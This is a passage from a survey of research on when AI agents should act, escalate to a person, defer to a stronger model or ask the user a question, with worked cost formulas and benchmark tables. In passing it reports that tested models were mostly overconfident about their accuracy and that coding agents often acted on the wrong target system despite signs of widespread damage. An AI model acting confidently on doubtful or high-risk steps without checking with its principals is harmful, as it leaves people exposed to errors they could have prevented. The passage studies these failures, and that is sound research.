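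Unlike the conformal cut-off, this threshold needs calibrated confidence. If an agent overstates its chances by 10 points, a threshold of 75% works like one of 65%, and a case with a true 70% chance of success goes through without review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Underconfidence adds to the cost because it wastes people's time.

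### The thresholds that models bring with them

Models escalate at some level of doubt even when nobody has told them the costs. To find that level, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

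Each model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The prompt also included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model. For a loan, the figure might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, the researchers could find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

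The last column of the table applies the cost formula in reverse to show how costly a mistake would have to be, relative to asking a human, to justify that threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times the cost of asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
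| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A model with a low threshold acts even when it is likely to be wrong, while one with a high threshold escalates even when it is probably right. (The paper's introduction mistakenly reverses these.) A threshold over 100% comes from extending a straight line through the results, and means that the model would still escalate more than half the time with an accuracy figure of 100%.

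The right threshold depends on the costs, so none of these is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get an agent far more willing to act on doubtful cases. Caution also didn't vary consistently with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than GPT-5-nano.

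DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure, so a model's escalation rate depended on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred that estimate from the earlier results. If a model escalated 30% of the time without the figure, they looked for the stated accuracy at which it had also escalated 30% of the time. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Individual estimates are rough because the method is indirect and some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

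Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied belief averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. A model could also be overconfident and still reluctant to act. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were 97% accurate but escalated most of the time. To predict how often an agent will escalate, a designer has to measure both its overconfidence and its willingness to act.

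### Telling the model what a mistake costs

One possible remedy is to state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They then counted how often the models chose correctly between answering and escalating, given the 75% threshold that these costs imply.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
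| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor stated costs made much difference for Qwen alone. With reasoning but no stated costs, its predictions improved, but it escalated less often and let too many doubtful cases through. It needed the costs to decide when to escalate, and it needed reasoning to work out what they implied. GPT-5-mini gained from the stated costs even at its lowest reasoning setting, which still allows some reasoning.

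Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. They tested it on all four tasks, including the film task, which was not in the training data, with cost ratios from 2 to 50 and three ways of wording the costs. The model scored 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and wording and 98.3% in the other.

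Without the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. The model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. A made-up figure in that range gives the right decision when the cost ratio is extreme, but at a ratio of 4 the model was right only 48–68% of the time.

So the training taught the model to apply a threshold but did not improve its knowledge of its own accuracy. For a refund agent, the accuracy figure is the hard part, because the agent has no table showing that it gets 91% of cases like Mei Davis's right. The shop would have to build one from past results or use a trained confidence measure such as Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The software could then compare the figure with the threshold in one line of code, without training the model.

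### When the person can be wrong

In *Act or Escalate?*, the correct answer is whatever the person in the records decided, so every case that reaches a person ends correctly by definition. This is reasonable for the films, where the decision depends on the person's own preference. It is harder to accept for the hotel bookings, because the recorded decision is the guest's, and a hotel employee who received the case would also have to guess it.

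KnowNo similarly assumes that the person answers faithfully. Ren and colleagues note that their guarantee fails otherwise, and they leave human error to later work.

Human error is easy to add to the cost formula. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, does so for an agent that escalates to a stronger model, but the algebra is the same for a person. Let q be the chance that the helper is right. Escalating now costs c_ℓ + (1 − q)c_w, because the agent pays for the help and the helper may still get it wrong. Comparing this with (1 − p)c_w gives a new rule, which is to escalate when

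p < q − c_ℓ/c_w

If the person is always right, q is 1 and the threshold is the same as before. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold falls from 75% to 65% if the person is right 90% of the time. The agent that is 70% sure should now act, because the expected cost of acting is still 1.2 times the cost of asking, but the expected cost of escalating has risen from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 times. If the person is right less than a quarter of the time, the agent should never escalate.

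The reviewer's accuracy, q, can also change during the day. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most deferral rules assume a person's reliability is fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases make it vary. Their system checks the person's recent record before handing over a case, and it adapted to such changes better than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. If a shop's reviewer is right 98% of the time in the morning and 85% by late afternoon, the threshold at a cost ratio of 4 should fall from 73% to 60%.

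### Escalating where the person does better

A single value of q is still too crude, because people find some cases much easier than others. Suppose a refund agent with a cost ratio of 4 has two doubtful cases. In one, it must judge from a blurry photo whether a chair broke before or after delivery. In the other, Davis says an employee promised her an exception by phone, and staff can look up the call. The costs below are multiples of the cost of asking.

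| Case | Agent is right | Person is right | Cost of acting | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broken chair | 50% | 55% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| The promised exception | 70% | 98% | 1.2 | 1.08 |

The agent should escalate the second case rather than the chair. It is more confident about the second case, but the person has a 28-point advantage there, which is more than the 25 points needed to justify the review. With the chair, the person can hardly see more in the photo than the agent can. A plain threshold of 75% would send both cases to a person, and if there were time for only one review, the chair would get it because the agent is less sure about it.

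Research on learning to defer, in which a model learns when to leave a decision to someone else, starts by comparing how likely each is to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if only errors matter, the best policy is to defer exactly where the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring always has the same cost. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), one of the first papers on the subject, found in experiments that a model that learned to defer was more accurate than one that deferred without regard to the decision-maker's abilities, whatever share of cases was deferred.

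In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on photographs of the eye that doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately, and a group had then discussed it and agreed on a final grade. The researchers treated this final grade as the correct answer, so they didn't have to assume that the individual doctors were right.

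The doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%, so a hospital looking only at averages would give every photograph to the algorithm. Dividing the photographs between them in the best way lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. On about 5% of the photographs, individual doctors were more likely than the algorithm to be right. Giving the easy photographs to the algorithm also freed doctors to give second opinions on the rest, so the gain came partly from those second opinions and partly from choosing the right cases for the doctors.

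Raghu and colleagues chose the cases by training one model to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the algorithm's, then ranking the photographs by the difference. Ranking them by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat using only doctors or only the algorithm, but by less. Each ranking let them set aside a group of photographs on which the algorithm made no mistakes. This group was 35% of all the photographs with the uncertainty ranking and 44% with the difference ranking. Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable starting point when nothing is known about the person's errors. Ranking by the true differences in error, which nobody would know in practice, gave much better results still. Predicting more accurately who will be wrong could therefore help more than slightly improving the algorithm.

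A model can also learn to specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case with two groups of data, in which the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained alone has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If it learns to classify and defer at the same time, it can fit the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. A company that buys access to a language model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can still choose which cases to hand over to a person.

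The shop also doesn't always have to hand over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the expert has information the model lacks, and combining the two sources of information yields higher accuracy than either the expert or the model deciding alone. In Davis's second case, an employee could confirm what was said in the call, and the agent could then apply the policy itself.

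Timing also affects the person's advantage. Lin and colleagues observe that two runs can have the same risk of failure when only one is still recoverable. For example, an employee could have combined Yusuf Rossi's two exchanges into one request, but only before the agent processed the first. A threshold that changes during a task can partly account for this.

All of these rules need an estimate of how often people are right, and most shops don't have one because they treat an employee's decision as the correct answer. A shop could get one by giving a random sample of cases to both the agent and an employee, each without seeing the other's decision, and having a small group settle the disagreements. The sample has to include cases in which the agent is confident, because otherwise the shop won't find out where the agent is confidently wrong and an employee would have been right.

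## Handing uncertain steps to a stronger model

Human review is slow and expensive, so some agents run on a small, cheap model and send only their uncertain steps to a larger, stronger one before asking a person. This works if the small model can handle most steps and its confidence is low on the ones it would get wrong.

### How ReDAct hands over a step

ReDAct (short for "reason, defer, act") splits each turn of the ReAct loop into two calls. The small model writes a thought in the first call, then uses it in the second to pick an action from a list of available commands. The software then computes an uncertainty score, such as perplexity or mean token entropy, from the action's token probabilities. If the score is below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses its own action, which runs without a further check. On the next turn, the small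 model again proposes the action.

Piatrashyn and colleagues based the threshold on a budget of about five large-model calls per game, not on an error rate or a cost. They ran the small model alone on 100 ALFWorld games, recorded the score of every step, and chose the threshold that would have produced an average of five calls. The games had 2,411 steps in total, so about 500 steps, or 21%, had to score above the threshold.

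This procedure takes little compute because it never calls the large model, but that also makes it slightly inaccurate. Once the large model starts choosing some of the actions, the small model faces different situations and its scores change. With GPT-5.2 as the large model, the agent made 3.6 large-model calls per ALFWorld game instead of five. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest doing a trial run with both models and adjusting the threshold until the average number of calls is right.

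A designer who sets a budget this way still doesn't know how many mistakes will get through, and for a refund agent that number matters more than the number of calls.

### Uncertainty in the action or in the reasoning

The software could have scored the thought instead of the action. To compare the two, Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label all 2,411 steps as good or bad. Searching a likely cabinet counted as good, while returning for no reason to a place the agent had already searched counted as bad. It labeled 1,555 steps good and 856 bad.

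The table gives the AUROC of each signal, here the chance that a bad step gets a higher uncertainty score than a good one.

| Signal | Measured on the action | Measured on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

Measuring uncertainty on the action worked better, but the difference was small for sequence probability. Sequence probability depends partly on length, so it may have reflected a tendency to write longer thoughts when stuck. Methods that sample several actions and compare them did no better than the token scores and used more compute. Semantic entropy, for example, reached 0.665.

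Even the best of these signals is fairly weak. More than a third of the steps were bad, so a budget of 21% couldn't have covered them all. With an AUROC of 0.71, many of the steps the agent hands over will be good. The labels are also one model's ratings, and the same model later served as the large model in the tests.

### The value of good timing

The main tests used 400 ALFWorld games and 200 MiniGrid games. In MiniGrid, the agent must navigate a small grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The small model was Qwen3-80B. As a baseline, Piatrashyn and colleagues handed over steps at random, aiming for the same number of calls. The table gives the percentage of games won when perplexity was the trigger.

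| Environment and large model | Small model alone | Random steps handed over | Uncertain steps handed over | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 92.5 |

On ALFWorld, the agent matched GPT-5.2 while making about 15% as many GPT-5.2 calls (1,447 against 9,898). The 400 games cost $16.25, compared with $45.21 for GPT-5.2 alone and $9.22 for the small model alone. The agent finished 2.5 points ahead of GPT-5.2, a difference of only ten games. Thrift (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deferral for LLM Agents*, notes that the error ranges overlap and the lead could be noise.

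Most of the benefit didn't depend on when the agent handed over. With GPT-5.2 on ALFWorld, handing over at random steps raised the score by 8.7 points, and choosing the uncertain steps added another 3.8. Across the four rows, random handovers account for between half and four-fifths of the total gain. This may be because a stuck agent often needs only one sensible action from a better model to get moving again.

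Timing probably helps a little. Its advantage in any one row could be chance (3.8 points is 15 games), but it appears in all four rows, and on MiniGrid the random baseline did worse despite making more large-model calls.

The agent may not need an uncertainty score to get the timing right. On ALFWorld, most of the handovers came late in the task, when the small model had already gone off course. Lin and colleagues found that the step number alone predicted failure in ALFWorld better than stated confidence did. A rule that called the large model more often after, say, step 20 might bring some of the same benefit, but Piatrashyn and colleagues didn't test one.

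A second experiment found much the same pattern with far smaller models. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could call on a 7-billion-parameter one, using 100 tasks involving calendars, emails, files and searches. A small classifier estimated whether each proposed tool call would fail, based on token probabilities, the call's format, agreement among samples, earlier errors and the tool's risk.

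| Method | Tasks completed (%) | Actions by the larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 48 | 0 |
| One model chosen for each task | 57 | 30 |
| Random steps handed over | 60 | 30 |
| Doubtful steps handed over | 69 | 30 |
| Larger model alone | 82 | 100 |

Random handovers again produced more than half of the gain. The classifier beat random handovers by nine points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 18.8, so the true difference may be zero. Its 12-point lead over choosing a model once per task is more certain. That lead supports deciding at each step, since a task may not become difficult until the agent has seen some results.

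In a separate test on 52 single tool calls, token probabilities predicted failures with an AUROC of only 0.565, compared with 0.829 for the full set of signals. An ALFWorld agent picks from a list of commands, but an agent that calls tools also has to fill in names, dates and amounts, and a small model may assign a high probability to a wrong value. The comparison with ReDAct is loose because both the tasks and the models differ.

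A test of this kind should always include handovers at randomly chosen steps, because otherwise a benefit from the stronger model is easy to mistake for a benefit from a good confidence signal.

### Giving up partway through

ReDAct decides whether to escalate only after the small model has proposed an action. Shaikh considers whether a model could detect sooner, while still writing, that it's unlikely to succeed. This makes escalation a stopping problem, in which the junior model either hands over to a senior model after each step or uses more compute on another step of its own.

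The simplest rule extends the one-off threshold for a fallible helper, q − g/L. Here q is the chance that the senior's answer will be right, g the cost of escalating and L the cost of an error. Let p be the junior's estimate that its own finished answer will be right. If it has n steps left, at a cost of k each, it should escalate when

p < q − g/L + nk/L

The last term raises the threshold when the junior still has a lot of work to pay for.

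Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time, and the penalties are 0.15 for escalating, 1 for an error and 0.002 for each step. With 20 steps left, the weaker model should escalate if its confidence is below 0.90 − 0.15 + 0.04 = 79%. At 77% confidence it should escalate, because the expected penalty is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 for escalating and 0.04 + 0.23 = 0.27 for finishing the task itself. With no steps left, the threshold falls to 75%, so at the same confidence it should give its own answer, with an expected penalty of 0.23.

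This rule is flawed because it compares escalating now only with never escalating. The junior could also write one more step and then use the result to decide whether to escalate. In Shaikh's simulation, which used these costs and 40 steps per question, the junior was right 60% of the time on its own. Its estimate therefore started at 60%, far below the opening threshold of about 83%, and it escalated 62% of the questions after a single step.

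A better rule is calculated backwards from the last step. There, the junior either escalates or answers, whichever has the lower expected cost. One step earlier, it compares the cost of escalating with k plus the expected cost of that last decision, averaged over what the extra step might reveal. Repeating this for each earlier step gives a threshold for every step. In the simulation, the thresholds rose slowly from 2% to 8% and then jumped to 75% at the last step. The early thresholds were low because waiting cost so little that the junior should escalate early only if it was almost certain to fail.

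| Rule | Questions escalated (%) | Accuracy (%) | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 60.1 | 0.479 |
| Always escalate | 100 | 90.1 | 0.249 |
| Simple threshold | 68 | 93.4 | 0.195 |
| Thresholds worked out backwards | 40 | 96.0 | 0.151 |

Accuracy goes above the senior's own 90% because the simulation assumes the senior is equally reliable on easy and hard questions. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from this result. A single threshold, tuned by trial and error, did nearly as well as the full calculation, with 95.8% accuracy for the same amount of computation.

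Very low early thresholds make sense only while the next step is harmless. An agent can look up Mei Davis's order on weak evidence, since a wasted lookup does almost no harm. But calling the return tool is more like the last step in the simulation, so the agent should be about 75% confident before making that call, however many steps remain.

### Why confident errors defeat the rule

The weaker model estimates its confidence, p, from signals such as token entropy. If a wrong answer produces the same signals as a right one, p stays high and the weaker model never hands the step to the stronger one. Raising the threshold doesn't separate the two cases, because it sends the right answers to the stronger model as well.

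Suppose the junior model estimates an 85% chance that its finished answer is right, but the true chance is 40%. It keeps the answer, with an expected loss of 0.60, when escalating would have meant a loss of 0.25. Shaikh proves that at the simple threshold, errors of this kind raise the average loss by at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true chances. More accurate estimates therefore lower this limit, and improving them helps more than refining the rule for using them.

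Shaikh also simulated the problem by giving some wrong answers the signals of right ones. When 30% of the wrong answers were altered this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A drop in an agent's escalation rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has improved.

One possible remedy is to compare the answers of different models, since a second model may not share the junior's mistake.

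### A first test on real models

Shaikh published three predictions before testing them on real models. The test used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short Python problems from MBPP. The smaller model estimated its chance of success from running averages of three token signals and handed over to the larger one as soon as the estimate fell below a fixed threshold.

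As predicted, the estimate became more informative as the junior wrote more, with the AUROC rising from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end. Between about a quarter and half of the way through, the entropy of individual steps stopped distinguishing good programs from bad ones, partly because some wrong programs had low entropy. The running estimate held steady then because it also included evidence from earlier steps.

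The test also supported the prediction that stopping early would beat other ways of choosing when to escalate. To reach 75% accuracy, the models wrote 30% fewer tokens than when the junior always finished before deciding. This figure counts tokens from the larger and smaller models equally, so the saving in money could be different. With a threshold of 50%, the junior handed over 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through. Shaikh had also predicted that the method would beat a router that picks a model before either starts, but didn't test one.

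The test didn't cover the remaining prediction, that the advantage would shrink as calibration got worse. It also didn't cover the thresholds calculated by working backwards, which are the main theoretical contribution. The models only wrote programs, so the result may not carry over to agents that act through tools.

The test exposed a problem with using a single value for q. The senior solved 80.9% of the problems but only 54 of the 97 that the junior got wrong, or 56%. Two models from the same family tend to fail on the same problems. A designer who puts the senior's average accuracy into the formula will therefore escalate too often, and should measure q on the cases the junior hands over.

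### Two models and then a person

If the larger model is also unsure, the agent can pass the decision to a person. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built such a chain from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and finally a human expert.

The two handovers depend on different measures. A question goes from the small model to the large model if the small model's estimated chance of being right is too low, and to the person if that estimate is too uncertain. The software fits the estimate to 100 past answers, so a figure of 60% is less certain if few of those answers resembled the new one. A question can therefore go straight from the small model to the person.

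Fanconi and van der Schaar used the correct answers in place of an expert's, and set the penalty for asking the expert at a tenth of the penalty for an error. The chain used each expert answer to adjust its thresholds. Across 1,000 questions from each of four sets, the chain had a lower total penalty than either model alone on two sets of school science questions and one set of medical questions. The result on the other medical set, MedQA, was unclear, probably because the confidence estimates were poor.

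They also found it cheaper to have the large model judge the small model's answer with a single "yes" or "no", because reading an answer costs much less than writing one. On the science questions, this gave clearly more accuracy for the money than having the small model judge its own answers, but on the medical questions it made no reliable difference.

### LoMASA, a sales assistant

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) applies a similar chain to price quotes for business customers and runs on one desktop computer. After each change to an order, such as a discount request, the system decides whether to commit to the quote, commit with conditions, or hold, and whether to involve a manager.

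Ordinary software computes every price and margin. It also applies two fixed rules, which send the decision to a manager if the profit margin is below 5% or the discount is above 8%, however confident the models are. Other decisions follow this chain:

1. A fast model (Qwen3.6-35B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time) answers both questions as multiple choice. As in KnowNo, its confidence comes from the probabilities of the option labels.
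2. If its confidence is below 73.9% on the commitment or 61.9% on involving the manager, a slow model (Qwen3.8-27B) reasons about the case and answers again.
3. If the slow model's confidence is below 99.7%, the salesperson decides.

Liu and Du used 300 practice episodes to set each threshold at the lowest value where no more than 10% of the accepted decisions were wrong. The slow model's threshold is so high because the model was often wrong about the difficult cases that reached it, even when its confidence was close to 100%.

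The test had 500 simulated episodes with 1,512 decisions.

| Who decided | Decisions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, because of a fixed rule | 643 | 42.5 |
| Salesperson, because the models were unsure | 295 | 19.5 |
| Manager, because the models chose to escalate | 53 | 3.5 |
| Nobody, because the models settled it | 521 | 34.5 |

Liu and Du count the last two rows together as automatic, which gives 38.0%, but a manager still has to handle 53 of those cases. For these combined cases, the system's decisions about commitment were 89.4% accurate, just below the 90% target. A simple program that followed the pricing policy at today's costs was equally accurate.

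The models' advantage was in spotting risk. They automatically made 15 commitments whose margin fell below the floor the next day, compared with 26 for the simple program. The difference came from the 53 cases they sent to the manager, of which 11 were justified. That is about five reviews for each bad commitment avoided, which is worthwhile if a bad commitment costs more than five times as much as a review. This estimate assumes the manager would have stopped all 11, although the manager doesn't know the next day's costs either.

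The slow model made little difference. It settled only 1.5% of the commitment decisions, and most of the cases it received still went to the salesperson. Liu and Du also had it make every decision in 30 episodes. It agreed with the fast model on all 53 decisions the fast model had been confident enough to make, but took a median of 47 seconds per decision, compared with under 3 for the chain. They conclude that the system could skip this stage and use the slow model only to write messages.

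The slow model probably didn't help because the uncertainty was about tomorrow's costs, which longer reasoning can't supply. It also wasn't clearly stronger than the fast model. But adding eight similar past cases and their outcomes to the prompt raised the fast model's accuracy on whether to involve the manager from 71.6% to 89.7%.

A designer should therefore identify what the small model lacks before adding a larger one. ReDAct's large model could help because a better reasoner can detect from the same history that the agent is repeating the same steps. Thrift argues that an accounting agent with a doubtful entry should often ask the user instead, because the right entry depends on what the user intended. Switching to a larger model wouldn't reveal how Davis wants her refund paid either.

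## Asking the user when a request is unclear

An agent can't determine from a single confidence score whether to ask Mei Davis about her preferences or check the shop's policy, so some researchers have tried measuring the two kinds of doubt separately.

### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has a ReAct agent report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is the chance that the next action brings the task closer to completion, given what the agent takes the request to mean. Request uncertainty measures how much the user has left open:

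- 0 means that the request has exactly one correct interpretation.
- 0.5 means that at least one choice is open and the user probably has an unstated preference.
- 1 means that critical details are missing and many interpretations are equally valid.

The agent rates its uncertainty about the request, and explains the rating, before it picks an action. If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask the user to clarify. Low confidence in the action doesn't trigger a question. Both ratings stay in the context for later steps.

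"Find me a shirt" should score at least 0.5 for request uncertainty, since most people care about color and size. If the user has given both but the shop lists twenty similar shirts, request uncertainty should be low, but action confidence may also be low.

To test the method, Matsnev made half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld unclear. He removed details such as "black" or "leather" from the shopping requests, leaving only the type of product and the price limit. The household requests were missing either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked about an unclear task, the software revealed the original request and the run continued.

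Two other methods used a single confidence score. Only one kept the score and the agent's concerns in the context, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on reflection. Both could ask the user for clarification, but the score didn't trigger these requests.

The table averages results from five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2. Precision (P) is the share of tasks the agent asked about that were unclear, and recall (R) is the share of unclear tasks that it asked about. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). A decision is right if the agent asks about an unclear task or doesn't ask about a clear one. The last row is a calculation for an agent that always asks.

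| Method | ALFWorld F1 | ALFWorld right decisions (%) | WebShop F1 | WebShop right decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.39 | 58 | 0.18 | 32 |
| One score, kept in the context | 0.50 | 63 | 0.21 | 29 |
| Two scores | 0.68 | 68 | 0.46 | 49 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50 | 0.67 | 50 |

Two scores worked better than one in both environments, but on WebShop the agents still did no better than chance. With one score, four of the five models asked about clear shopping requests more often than about unclear ones. A detailed request is harder to match, so the models may have been asking because they couldn't find the product, a confusion the second score should prevent.

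The results also depended heavily on the model. On WebShop, the second score raised GLM-4.7's F1 from 0.41 to 0.76 but raised GPT-5.1's only from 0.13 to 0.15. Raising the threshold to 0.75 gave DeepSeek its best ALFWorld F1, 0.88, but GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking, and its F1 fell to 0.07. A designer therefore has to set this threshold separately for each model.

The extra instructions may also distract the agent from its task. Across all models and five sets of tasks, the agent's average success rate was 28.6% with one score and 27.0% with two. That difference could be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's success rate on REAL, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that in runs where only the two-score agent failed, it often reasoned at length about whether the request was clear and said little about its action.

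### The value of a question

Even when a request is unclear, a question may not be worth asking. Let w be the chance that the agent goes wrong if it guesses, w′ the chance that it still goes wrong after hearing the answer, L the cost of going wrong, and c the cost of the question. The agent should ask when

(w − w′)L > c

Suppose a wrong guess does ten units of harm, a question does one, and the answer would remove any chance of guessing wrong, so w′ is zero. If the agent has a 40% chance of guessing wrong, asking prevents four units of harm on average, so the agent should ask. At 5%, asking prevents only half a unit, so the agent should guess. The break-even point is 10%. The agent also shouldn't ask if the answer would only lower the risk from 40% to 35%, because that again prevents only half a unit.

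Asking the user about an unclear request follows the escalation rule for a fallible helper, with the user as the helper. Here w′ depends on the question, because users usually know their own preferences better than the policy can infer them.

A question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different actions. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking for the user's favorite airline would tell the agent something about the user but wouldn't help it choose, while asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice.

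The cost c is harder to estimate. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide it into the interruption to the user's work, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust the agent loses by asking too many questions.

As with escalation, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. But *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents barely adjust to the potential harm. It tested five setups of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 types of task in deploying and running software. When the instruction left the target system unclear, the agents often acted on the wrong one, and signs that an action could do widespread damage had only a weak effect. This is another reason for software to pause before high-risk calls.

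### Coding agents that can ask

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) removed details from the problem reports in SWE-bench Verified and let agents question a simulated user. One setup used a single agent that could ask questions while it worked. The other added a second agent that only read the trajectory and checked it for missing information, leaving the main agent to work on the code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

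| Setup | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions | 54.8 |
| Details missing, one agent that can ask | 61.2 |
| Details missing, separate agent to detect gaps | 69.4 |
| Full report | 70.4 |

The separate agent recovered almost all of the performance lost to the missing details. It also chose well when to ask. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about this research, reports that the agent asked questions on 68.8% of the problems, with about three questions each. It solved 76.9% of the rest, compared with 77.6% when no questions were possible, so it lost almost nothing by not asking. These figures imply that questions raised its success on the problems where it asked from about 44% to 66%.

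Asking more questions didn't lead to more solved problems. Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of the problems and averaged 8.7 questions, but it also solved 69.4%. The single Claude agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, when it might already have built on a wrong guess. With the separate agent, most questions came in the early and middle stages.

Pu and colleagues tested longer tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which involves many different tools; TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace; and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of code repairs. They deleted one or two pieces of information from each request, such as the goal, a limit, or the location of a file. They then ran agents on the altered requests to find out which deletions mattered, and kept 285 of them, including some that agents could still complete.

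A language model that had the original request played the user. It answered only questions about the deleted information and otherwise told the agent to use its own judgment. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Tasks and model | Full request | Information deleted | Deleted, but agent can ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
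| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 31.8 | 38.9 | 48 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |

Asking usually helped, but most agents still scored well below what they achieved when given the full request, partly because of flaws in their questions. They commonly combined several questions into one, and they left out necessary questions more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

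The researchers also compared agent designs, using GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany. The plan-and-execute agent asked questions most often, in 80% of runs, perhaps because writing a plan exposes gaps in the request. When agents could ask, the plan-and-execute and Reflexion agents did best on tasks that couldn't be completed without the deleted information, solving about 18%. Across all tasks, however, a simple agent that used neither method solved the most.

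### Testing whether the answer would change the program

Instead of asking a model whether a question matters, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, run code to find out. Their method has four steps:

1. A model lists possible questions about a programming request, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. The software runs all six on at least seven inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.
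4. The model asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to a limit of five, and drops any that earlier answers have settled.

The third step tests directly whether the answer would change what the agent does. Using three programs for each answer makes it less likely that a bug in one of them will be mistaken for a real difference.

The test used 80 complete programming requests and 419 that left some behavior open, such as how to handle unusual inputs. The benchmark supplied the questions worth asking and their answers. Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with Claude Code and with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, running all three on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The figures are percentages.

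| Method | Needed questions that it asked | Its questions that were needed | Complete requests it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.3 | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| OpenHands | 8.4 | 14.3 | 32.5 |
| CONTRA | 20.7 | 19.1 | 5.0 |

CONTRA asked more than three times as many of the needed questions as Claude Code, without bothering users more often about complete requests. It still missed four-fifths of the needed questions. Claude Code's results could be quite different with Anthropic's own models.

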